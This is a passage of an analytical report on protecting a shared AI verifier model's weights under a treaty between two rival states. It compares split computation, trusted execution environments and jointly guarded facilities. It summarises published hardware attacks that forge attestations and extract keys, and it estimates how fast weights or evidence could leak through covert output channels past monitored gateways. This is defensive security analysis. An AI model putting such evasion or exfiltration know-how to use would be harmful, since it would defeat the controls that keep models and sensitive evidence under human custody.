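Splitting the model in half is a much faster way to keep either party from holding all of it. A runs the first forty layers on its own computers and sends the resulting numbers to B, which runs the other forty. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, A would send about 4,096 numbers for each token. At two bytes each, that is about 8 kilobytes, compared with roughly 2 gigabytes under PUMA.

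This offers less secrecy than Beaver triples, which hide each weight completely, because each state can read half the weights. A thief who robs both states gets the whole model. Either state might also train a replacement for the missing half, which is probably easier than training an entire model. B can also learn a good deal about A's evidence from the numbers it receives. Das and colleagues report severe attacks on schemes of this type, in which researchers reconstructed the input from the numbers passed between the parts, or recovered weights that the designers had tried to hide by shuffling.

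Dividing the layers doesn't prevent modification either. A can retrain its forty layers to make one laboratory's records look harmless, and B can't detect this from the numbers alone. Either state can also stop the computation, so the arrangement leaves both exposed to all three custody failures. They might still use it for a published model, whose weights need no protection, but then each state could run its own copy.

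### Which tasks can wait

Whether this method is practical depends partly on how long the treaty lets A and B wait, but more on the size of the model and the length of the text. Small models that read short documents are practical now. FuseFSS runs the larger version of BERT on 128 tokens, enough for a typical purchase order, in 3 seconds. At that speed, the two states could screen 50,000 purchase orders in under two days. Mosformer suggests that protection against cheating is also practical for models of this size. The Hamburg model for bacterial strains might also be suitable.

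A large model could answer a few short questions. Suppose A amends one page of its annual declaration and B wants to know whether the new wording describes a banned activity. A one-word answer needs only one token. For a model with 405 billion weights, this is projected to take some minutes to compute and more than an hour to deliver the random data, perhaps several times that for a full page. A delay of weeks would be acceptable for annual reports, because governments already take months to review them.

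An urgent inspection of ten thousand pages could not meet a 72-hour deadline, even with a model of only 7 billion weights. A verdict that requires a model the size of the verifier to write pages of reasoning could not meet it either.

MPC therefore takes the least computation for the models that outsiders have least reason to steal. A would still have reason to steal them to practise evasion, and secret-sharing the weights would prevent the theft. For a large verifier with a short deadline, A and B would have to consider sealed hardware, which runs models at close to normal speed but requires both states to trust whoever made it.

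## Trusted execution environments

With sealed hardware, State A and State B let a single computer read the weights but try to stop its operators from reading them. The usual method is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor.

### From protected memory to a released key

On an ordinary server, the operating system and its administrator can read every program's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) blocks these reads in hardware. The processor encrypts whatever it sends to the memory chips, using a key that no software can read, and switches off the debugging tools that would reveal what the program is doing. The operator can still see which parts of memory the program uses, as Gloria Z points out, but not what is in them.

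Hidden memory is no help if the program inside it is the wrong one, so the chip also measures the software as it loads. It keeps a value r in a register that software can't overwrite. Before each component runs, the chip hashes it and replaces r with

r′ = H(r ‖ H(component)),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Altering, adding or reordering any component changes the final value. B can do the same calculation on its own copy of the agreed software, so it knows in advance what r should be.

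The chip then signs a report containing r. The signed report is called an attestation. The signing key traces back to a secret that the manufacturer put into the silicon, and a chain of certificates links this key to the manufacturer's root key, so B can check that the signature comes from a genuine chip.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by an AI security company and an AI developer, explains how to make the release of a decryption key depend on an attestation. A and B could adapt the procedure to a split key, with the machine in the neutral state N:

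1. N starts the machine, and the agreed loading program creates a pair of keys inside the TEE. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the TEE has the private key that decrypts it.
2. Each shareholder sends the machine a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs an attestation containing the measurement, the public key and the random numbers, so N can't reuse an old one.
4. Each shareholder checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value in the treaty.
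5. If both are right, the shareholder encrypts its share with the public key and sends it.
6. The TEE combines the shares, decrypts the terabyte of weights and compares its hash with the one in the treaty.

If the hardware works, no person and no ordinary computer ever has the whole key.

The hash check in step 6 is easy to leave out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general loading program that works with many models and contains no secrets, so that everyone can read its source code. But this program has the same measurement whichever model it loads. A corrupt custodian could pass every other check and give it a doctored file, unless the program contains the treaty's hash and stops when the file doesn't match.

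A and B also need to know that the program they measure comes from the source code they read. If A alone compiles it, B can't rule out that A added something. A reproducible build solves this problem by letting each state compile the code on its own computers and get a bit-for-bit identical file. If somebody later finds a flaw in the program, the shareholders have to stop accepting its measurement. Otherwise, the custodian could start the flawed version, obtain the key legitimately and use the flaw to extract it.

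According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the key to originate inside the TEE and never leave it. Thieves would then have no holders of key shares to target, but if the machine broke, the only key would be lost. Splitting the key into shares is a reasonable compromise for two states that also fear losing the verifier.

### Extending the protection to graphics processors

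Most AI chips are graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor and have their own memory, so a TEE on the main processor doesn't cover them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a makeshift solution that gives the TEE exclusive use of an ordinary GPU. The weights still travel to the GPU unencrypted, and they warn that this is not airtight. A and B should insist on GPUs with built-in protection, which receive the weights encrypted, decrypt them in private memory and produce their own attestations.

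The H100 was Nvidia's first chip to offer a trusted execution environment. Nvidia has published little about how it works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture. The chip's attestation contains 64 records of its firmware and settings, and five certificates link the attestation to Nvidia's root key. The main processor compares the records with reference values that it downloads from Nvidia.

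Gu and colleagues also tested how much an outsider on the host machine could still see. With protection on, 99.78% of the GPU's control fields returned only zeros, but 1,042 returned other values, and most of these fields are not publicly documented. The commands sent to the GPU's control processor were encrypted, but some of the information about them was not, so a host could track the commands and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop some. This would not let the host read the weights, but it is more access than A and B would want a suspect to have.

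The H100's protection needs a TEE on the server's main processor, which in these servers comes from Intel or AMD, so a flaw in that processor can expose the verifier. The researchers could test only one GPU at a time because their machine didn't support protection across several. The verifier would need thirteen H100s, or eight newer chips with more memory, and the links between them need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave those links out of their design.

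Running a model in a trusted execution environment seems to slow it only slightly. In 2024 Phala Network, a company that rents out protected machines, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries on one H100, and almost none for larger models. Most of the extra time goes to encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU, and this is a smaller share of the total for a large model, which spends longer calculating. Nvidia says that its later Blackwell chips, which also encrypt the links between GPUs, run at nearly full speed. Both companies have a commercial interest in these figures, and the slowdown could be different for a model of the verifier's size. Still, if an unprotected machine wrote a 2,000-token verdict in 40 seconds, a 7% slowdown would add about three seconds. Even the fastest arrangement for joint computation would take a projected nine days, not counting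 the dealer's work.

### What A and B have to trust

B has to trust that the chip isolates its memory. Most of the design is secret, and neither state can see every step of manufacture. If A's government persuaded a chip company to plant a weakness, B would struggle to distinguish it from the accidental flaws that researchers regularly discover.

The vendor's root keys are at least as important. As Gloria Z explains, anyone who has a chip's signing key, or who can certify a new one, can produce valid attestations for any software without having the chip. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of every processor they ship, and that a secret legal order could force them to hand these over. The paper acknowledges that this is speculation, but B can't disprove it and would have good reason to worry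 if the vendor were in A.

The measurement must also cover everything that can affect the program, which is as hard as it was for the hash of the model. When a protected machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware and can contain small programs that the protected operating system runs. The BadAML attack used such tables to reach memory that the TEE was supposed to protect. *Physical integrity* reports that Google's cloud service supplies the tables without signed reference values, so customers have nothing to check them against.

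Finally, somebody has to guard the building, because an ordinary attestation shows which software is running but not where. Google publishes the startup software for its protected machines, so anyone could run it on a suitable server in a basement and get an attestation that looks just like one from Google's data centre. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a related problem, in which an attacker can silently divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. Sardar's team tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. B might therefore check N's machine and then send its satellite photographs to A's machine.

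### Why commercial designs leave out physical attacks

TEEs exist mainly for businesses that rent computers in the cloud and worry about hackers and dishonest administrators. The cloud company's guards and locked cages keep strangers away from the hardware. The company itself could attack the hardware, but a whistleblower could ruin its business. An industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium, therefore aims only to ensure that attacking a TEE isn't "economically or logically viable". Nvidia's protection doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its memory.

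Stronger protection would also limit the size of the programs a TEE can hold. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel's older TEEs for personal computers could protect up to 512 megabytes of memory. To reach a terabyte on servers, Intel used weaker encryption and gave up some safeguards against tampering.

The commercial assumptions are sensible for a bank renting a server, but they fail when the operator is a host state. The guards work for the host, which has no customers to lose and can jail a whistleblower. It can also buy a hundred identical servers and ruin ninety-nine while learning how to break into the last. The draft SL5 standard assumes an attacker may have up to $1 billion and several years, but two attacks published in 2025 needed much less money and time.

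### WireTap and TEE.fail

WireTap, made public in September 2025, extracted a signing key from an Intel server in under 45 minutes with equipment that cost less than $1,000. It used the key to forge attestations that Intel's checking software accepted. With one of these, it joined the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data inside TEEs, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

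WireTap worked only on an older type of memory. A month later, TEE.fail did the same to current Intel servers, again for under $1,000 and in about 15 minutes. One forged attestation contained a nonsensical measurement and still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. TEE.fail also extracted secret keys from a protected program on a new AMD processor. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, which is too expensive for hobbyists but probably not for a government.

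Nvidia's protection failed as a result, although nobody had broken into a GPU. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, that protection relies on the main processor's TEE. Once the researchers could forge the processor's attestation, they presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own and ran AI programs with no protection.

Suppose A hosts the verifier and extracts an attestation key from one of its own servers. A could then use an ordinary computer to forge an attestation that the agreed program was running inside a TEE. The other shareholders would find the signature valid and send their shares, and A would have the readable weights. A could also run a doctored model and attach a forged attestation to every verdict.

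Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to withstand attacks that require physical access. Intel said it couldn't repair the encryption with an update, and AMD planned no update. The affected chips will therefore remain vulnerable.

### What changed in 2026

Physical attacks have become cheaper and harder to notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built from $159 worth of parts. An attacker needs one short visit to install it and can do everything else in software. On Intel's current TEE, TDX, the researchers made their own machine falsely attest that it was running trusted software. Under TDX's default setting, they could also copy the memory of somebody else's protected machine and leave it running with no sign of tampering. A stricter setting prevents the copying but not the false attestation. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop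 Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the device also works against SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker might get to the hardware, all of which a host state could use: a corrupt insider, tampering during delivery, and government compulsion.

Other attacks on AMD's chips don't require physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how someone who controls a server's software can read and change protected memory or forge valid attestations. *SKYFALL* presents a separate flaw that leaks data from protected machines. Guards at N's building wouldn't stop either attack, because the custodian already controls the server's software.

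Vendors can often fix software flaws, but not the physical ones, with an update. But an update changes the measurement, so A and B would both have to approve it, and the verifier would remain exposed until they did. They would also need proof that N had installed it. To provide such proof, AMD ties each chip's signing key to its firmware version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract, using only software, the secret seed from which those keys are derived on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. A chip of that generation with outdated firmware could then presumably attest that it was up to date.

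Intel is retiring its older TEE, SGX, and concentrating on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that the company will support existing SGX servers into the early 2030s. SGX protects a single program, whereas TDX protects an entire virtual machine with its own operating system. TDX is more practical for a large model, but it gives A and B far more code to inspect. A treaty meant to last twenty years would have to survive several such hardware changes.

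### Keeping the host out of the machine

A and B could put the whole server in a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows whether anyone has opened it. This is good enough for a warhead container, since inspectors who find a broken seal can still look for the warhead. But an attacker could steal the weights in minutes, and if inspectors found the broken seal the following month, B would be too late to prevent the theft.

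A better enclosure surrounds the electronics with a fine wire mesh and erases the keys if anyone cuts the mesh. Banks have used small security modules of this type for decades. An eight-GPU server is much harder to enclose because it can draw ten kilowatts, coolant and cables have to pass through the walls, and technicians have to replace failed parts. AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips on 12 November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. These chips are for embedded equipment and are far too small for the verifier, though one might protect a share of the key.

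An enclosure that erases its keys can also cause an outage. State A could trigger the erasure by drilling a hole and blaming a careless electrician. The holders of the key shares could supply the key again after both states had inspected the machine, so the result would be a few days' delay rather than stolen weights. This is a good trade-off if they fear theft more than delay.

Another response is to have someone vouch for the hardware's location. Intel has published a specification for Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The tools for using it hadn't shipped when *Physical integrity* appeared, and AMD had announced nothing similar. A separate project sends witnesses to check that a server is where its owner claims. The project plans to add the method in *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which uses a security chip to link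 a protected machine to a known data centre.

The value of an endorsement depends on who signs it. If A hosts the verifier, A's signature confirms only that A, the main suspect, has the machine. A signature from N would give more assurance, and signatures from inspectors from both rivals would be better still. The inspectors could choose the processors at random, watch N's engineers install them, reset their identities and record the new ones. The shareholders would then send their shares only to those processors. Chuang and colleagues also suggest approving individual processors, which would stop A from using a key extracted from a practice server at home. A would instead have to attack a machine that B's people were watching.

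Open chip designs let outsiders look for hidden weaknesses. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, which develop security components with open designs, and Google's Chromebooks already use some open silicon. These components check software and guard keys, but they don't run large models. An open design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so A and B would still have to take randomly chosen chips apart and compare them with the design.

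More ambitious research aims to build chips that regenerate their signing key from tiny physical irregularities in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing tends to destroy these irregularities, which could make physical attacks much harder. The design might also reduce the need to trust the vendor with a key. The research programme for this component alone is due to take four years, and a complete open TEE still needs a feasibility study.

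Until then, A and B could use chips from both sides. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable. Running every query on one machine from each side improves integrity but weakens secrecy, as extra copies do. If each vendor independently has a 20% chance of having planted a flaw, there is a 36% chance that at least one machine can leak the weights, but only a 4% chance that both can falsify a verdict.

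A and B can improve secrecy by connecting the two vendors' equipment in series. A machine from A's vendor runs the model and connects to the outside only through a small filter built in B, which lets out only a YES or a NO. The weights can then leak over the network only if both devices fail, which reduces the risk to 4%. The filter does not protect the weights from someone in the server room with a $159 device.

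Buying processors from both sides also doesn't guarantee that their weaknesses are independent. The Chinese company Hygon makes server processors with their own TEE, but they descend from a design that AMD licensed to a joint venture in 2016. The two families could share weaknesses, and a thief who found one of these could use it against both.

### How well it prevents theft, modification and denial

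What a TEE protects against depends on who is attacking.

| Failure | Administrator with software access only | Host state with access to the hardware | Chip vendor, or a government that can give it orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Usually prevented, until someone finds a flaw | Possible with a forged attestation | Possible with a falsely certified key |
| Unilateral modification | Exposed by the attestation | Hidden by a forged attestation | Hidden by a forged attestation |
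| Denial of access | Not prevented | Not prevented | Possible by revoking certificates |

A TEE in N's building is worth having because N's technicians couldn't obey a secret order to copy the weights just by plugging in a drive. N would have to send specialists with a device into the server room, and more people would know about it. In A's building, a TEE would protect the weights from A's contractors and from foreign hackers, but B shouldn't rely on it to stop A's government.

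Modification is easier to detect than theft because B can check for it without relying on the chip. A cryptographic proof or a re-run on a clean machine would expose a false verdict even if its attestation appeared valid.

A TEE gives no protection against denial because, as Gu and colleagues note, whoever controls the host can stop the service at will. The chip vendor may be able to stop it too. Before accepting a GPU, the standard software checks with Nvidia's online service that the chip's certificates are still valid. If the vendor were in A, A's government could order it to revoke the certificates or shut down the online service. A and B should therefore write their own checking software, store the reference values at the site and accept a revocation only if both agree to it.

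Even a short power cut can keep the verifier offline long after power returns. The decrypted key exists only in the TEE's memory, so it is lost when the power fails, and restarting the verifier requires a new attestation and enough shares. A and B can't stop a running verifier by withholding their shares, but if A cuts the power for even a second during a crisis, they can withhold them to prevent a restart.

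## Combining the arrangements in a jointly guarded facility

Sealed hardware protects the weights fairly well from an administrator, but much less well from whoever controls the building. State A and State B could therefore put the machine in a building that neither controls alone, and also use hashes, encrypted copies and a split key. Nobody appears to have built such a facility. The closest published designs are for checking what a rival uses its AI chips for, which raises the same problem of getting two hostile states to rely on the same machines.

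### A building that both sides inspect

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) proposes a data centre in a neutral country that both rivals would inspect and guard. Nothing would normally go in or out unless both agreed. Inspectors would compare the building with its plans, identify every machine and cable, and install cameras and other sensors that can reveal tampering but not what the chips are computing. Both sides would read the software before it ran. Each might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building without the other's consent.

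The chips are harder to inspect than the building. According to Harack and colleagues, no known method can image tens of billions of transistors without destroying the chip, or prove that two chips are identical, so taking one apart doesn't verify the rest. They therefore favour putting checks in simpler equipment around the chips. This equipment could enclose a single chip, a pod (dozens to hundreds of chips that work together), a shipping container or a whole data centre.

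The verifier needs only eight to thirteen chips, so a locked cage smaller than a pod would be enough. A container's one advantage is that A and B could ship it out of the neutral state N if they expected a hostile government there. But Harack and colleagues call containers highly speculative. Replacing a broken chip would also require another joint inspection, so the container would have to carry spares.

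### Trusted clusters and glass links

In the "trusted clusters" that Baker and colleagues described in the same month, each side guards against what it fears. B would supply, guard and run the chips that check A's records, so that it could believe the answers. A would guard an outer room, search people on their way out and limit what the cables carry, so that it could believe its secrets stayed inside. A might also have to line the room with metal to block radio signals. Baker and colleagues concede that somebody could bribe the guards, but point out that A already runs this risk in its own data centres.

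This division works in only one direction, because A has no reason to trust what B's chips report about B's laboratories. The two states would need either a second cluster with the roles reversed or a room where each state has its own machine.

The second option resembles a 2026 proposal known as the Glass Perimeter. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, starts from the view that rivals will never agree on a chip they both trust. Thirty years of trying to build shared electronics for warhead inspections, by this account, produced nothing more complex than very simple chips. Each side therefore uses its own chips and watches the links between them:

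1. The evidence arrives as light in a glass fibre. A splitter, made by fusing fibres together, sends the same signal to every machine. It contains no electronics that could hide a flaw, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.
2. At least three machines do the same calculation. One side trusts the first, the other side trusts the second, and a third party supplies the third.
3. The machines compare results, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
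4. The side whose secrets are at stake receives the answer and sends it out again with its own equipment, at a time the original machine can't control. This removes any message hidden in the timing or colour of the light. Another splitter lets the other side check that the answer hasn't changed.

Cankaya puts this room inside the inspected state's own data centre, so that no secret has to leave. The room could be as small as three server racks. A shared verifier seems better placed in N's territory, because A's police could otherwise reach the weights.

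Most of the parts exist, but mainly for other purposes. The table follows Cankaya's account.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment that copies network traffic | Commercial products; Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to record trading traffic in Frankfurt | A version that hostile states have tested |
| A filter that removes hidden messages from traffic | A reprogrammed network switch | A version wired permanently into a simple chip |
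| Withholding output until a check succeeds | Routine in aircraft and railways; a prototype that rechecks a processor's work | A test with rival states' machines and a large model |
| A sealed room that gives only a simple result | Systems for measuring nuclear warheads | One that can run a large AI model, with a secure power supply |

Baker and colleagues also list trusted clusters among the things that still need to be built. Harack and colleagues think work on a neutral data centre could start at once, but say that its main security problems have no publicly known robust solution. So the evidence for a jointly guarded facility is mostly argument, plus tests of individual parts.

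### How fast the weights could leave

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much information a dishonest operator could smuggle past a monitored gateway. The proposed gateway hashes all of a data centre's traffic, overwrites the parts of each message that could hide information, and sends everything on a fixed schedule. It has been simulated in software but not built.

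The largest remaining leak is through the AI's output. Checks that re-run the model must tolerate small differences between honest runs, which lets the operator hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 chips each writing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

The verifier's one-word answers need far less. If the only way out carries 1 kilobit per second, the time to copy the weights is

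8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 254 years.

A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, losing some accuracy, would still need 63 years.

The same limit barely protects smaller secrets. Someone could send out a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second, and anyone who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it. Sending out ten thousand pages of A's laboratory records, at 2,000 characters a page, would take just under two days.

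The limit also has to cover radio, sound and signals in the power cables. Cankaya thinks it is much more achievable to keep these channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. That is enough to protect the weights, but Cankaya warns in the same draft that even a few leaked bits could matter when a rival's machine is reading secret evidence.

### The combined design

The following arrangement is an illustration, which nobody has tested. It involves A, B and three neutral states, one of which is N.

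1. At a sealing ceremony, engineers from A and B load the agreed weights onto a clean machine, run test dossiers, and record a hash of the weights, prompt and software in the treaty.
2. The machine makes three encrypted copies, each with a different key. A and B each take one home as a backup, and the third goes to a guarded room in N.
3. The machine makes a four-of-seven split of each key, with two shares each for A and B, kept in separate vaults, and one for each neutral state. The engineers then destroy the machine's storage.
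4. Guards from A and B occupy the room together, while N's police stay outside. The room contains two computers, one with chips from each rival's side, in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.
5. When a query arrives, engineers from both states inspect the computers. The shareholders check the attestations and send their shares of the third key.
6. Both computers examine the evidence. A small filter lets each of them send out one YES or NO, over a link that physically can't exceed 1 kilobit per second.
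7. The computers erase the key, the weights and the evidence.

The separate keys limit the damage from the quarter-second problem, because a leaked third key opens only the file in the guarded room, not the backups in A and B. The attestations also have to use the outgoing link, but they go out before the key arrives, when the computers have no weights to leak.

Each team of guards also has a switch that cuts the power and wipes the computers. The computers wipe themselves unless both teams send a signal every ten minutes, so neither team can overpower the other and carry on alone.

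### A bribes a neutral shareholder

With one neutral state's share of each key, A has three of the four shares it needs, so it can't decrypt anything yet. A also can't block the verifier or affect its verdicts by getting the bribed official to refuse, because B and the other two neutral states still have four shares between them.

A and B have lost their safety margin, and B probably doesn't know it. After a second bribe, A could decrypt the backup in its own vault, bypassing the guards, the cage and the slow link in the guarded room. The theft would leave no trace in N.

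Moving the backups to the other neutral states would help only a little, because a bribed official could supply the file along with the share. Requiring five shares would help more, because A would have to bribe all three neutral states. But B and one neutral state could then together block every verdict, including those about B.

### B withdraws its guards

Suppose B expects the next verdict to expose one of its laboratories and orders its guards home. The computers stop receiving B's signal and wipe themselves within ten minutes. B has stopped the verdict, but it hasn't obtained the weights or damaged the stored copies.

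A and any two neutral states have enough shares to restart without B. The treaty could let them do so after 72 hours, with guards from another neutral state replacing B's. B would then have to trust those guards to stop A from copying the weights, which would give B a reason to come back.

The restarted verifier would have less authority because B could claim that A tampered with it while B's guards were away. A cryptographic proof attached to the verdict would make that claim less credible.

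As with any split key, the holders who can proceed without B when it refuses could also proceed in secret. They would have to use A's backup somewhere else, because B's guards would be watching the room.

### The host state storms the building

Inviolability makes a raid by N a clear breach of the agreement, but it doesn't physically prevent one. Soldiers who raided the facility between verdicts would find an encrypted file and two computers with no weights in memory. N has one share of the key and would need three more to decrypt the file.

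While the verifier is producing a verdict, security depends on the guards using the switches to cut the power in time. Memory chips can keep their contents briefly after a power cut, so the processors should erase their memory-encryption keys first. If the guards are too slow, N gets the readable weights and whatever evidence the computers were processing. A and B can replace the verifier, but they can't undo the disclosure of the evidence.

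If there are a dozen verdicts a year and each takes three days, the weights are readable for 36 days, or about 10% of the year. This reduces the danger from a raid at a random time, but it helps less against N's own government, which can see the engineers arrive and time a raid accordingly.

The room is lost in either case. Harack and colleagues suggest several neutral facilities in different countries, and a second room that both sides had already inspected would shorten the outage. A and B have four shares between them, so they could restart from a backup without N's help. Before connecting the new room to anything, the engineers should re-encrypt the weights with a new key, because A and B might have kept copies of the old file.

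### A chip vendor is compromised

Suppose A's government gets the company that supplies one computer's chips to plant a flaw. Cankaya mentions a method that alters only the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. It adds no circuits, and inspectors would find it very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique good enough to rule out such tampering by a highly capable attacker.

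That computer's attestations can no longer be trusted, and it may answer NO whenever A's dossier contains a secret signal. The other computer should still answer YES. If the answers differ, B knows something is wrong, and engineers can run the dossier on a third machine. This protection fails if the two vendors' chips share a weakness, or if somebody hid the signal in the weights before the sealing ceremony.

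The weights are still fairly safe, because the flawed computer has no fast way to send them out and B's guards would notice anyone attaching a device. The evidence is more exposed, because a one-megabyte satellite photograph could leave in a little over two hours if the filter also failed. The state whose evidence is in the room should therefore have the final say over the filter's design, and the link should close as soon as both answers are out.

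### Every layer is another way to stop the verifier

The strongest argument against combining the arrangements is that more parties can then halt the system. With custody by A, only A can refuse to answer. In the combined design, either team of guards can wipe the computers, N can cut the power, a vendor can make its chips fail, and holders of four of the seven key shares can together withhold the key.

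Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of letting a thief through and a 5% chance of stopping the verifier in a given year. If the layers are independent and a thief has to pass all of them, three layers give a 0.1% risk of theft and a 14% risk of a stoppage. Five layers give 0.001% and 23%, so the last two reduce the risk of theft by about 0.1 percentage points and raise the risk of a stoppage by more than eight. These figures overstate the benefit of the extra layers, because a thief who bribes enough shareholders bypasses the room.

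Some layers can raise an alarm without stopping anything. Cankaya's design withholds the answer when the machines disagree, so any one machine can block a verdict. A faulty or dishonest machine could also leak information one bit at a time by failing deliberately, so the design needs an agreed limit on faults. The combined design releases both answers and marks the verdict as disputed. A and B don't get a clean verdict, but they learn that there is a dispute.

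They can leave out other layers, such as the boundary Harack and colleagues describe, which encrypts everything leaving a data centre with keys from both sides so that neither can read it alone. This would be useful for large files, but with a one-word verdict it would mainly let A refuse to decrypt a YES about itself.

The guards' switches have to be able to stop the computers, since an alarm is no use once the weights have gone. The backups and the 72-hour rule mean that B can stop the computers only temporarily, but it could cause several delays in a row by withdrawing its guards, then disputing their replacements, then demanding a new inspection. Three such delays would take nine days, which may be long enough to empty a laboratory. The treaty could allow each rival, say, five days of stoppages a year and treat anything beyond that as a violation in itself.

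An allowance requires somebody to decide who caused each stoppage. Cankaya notes that a mismatch between machines doesn't show whether the cause was an attack, a software error or a cosmic ray. A and B would first need to run the facility on invented dossiers for some months to learn how often it fails when nobody is cheating.
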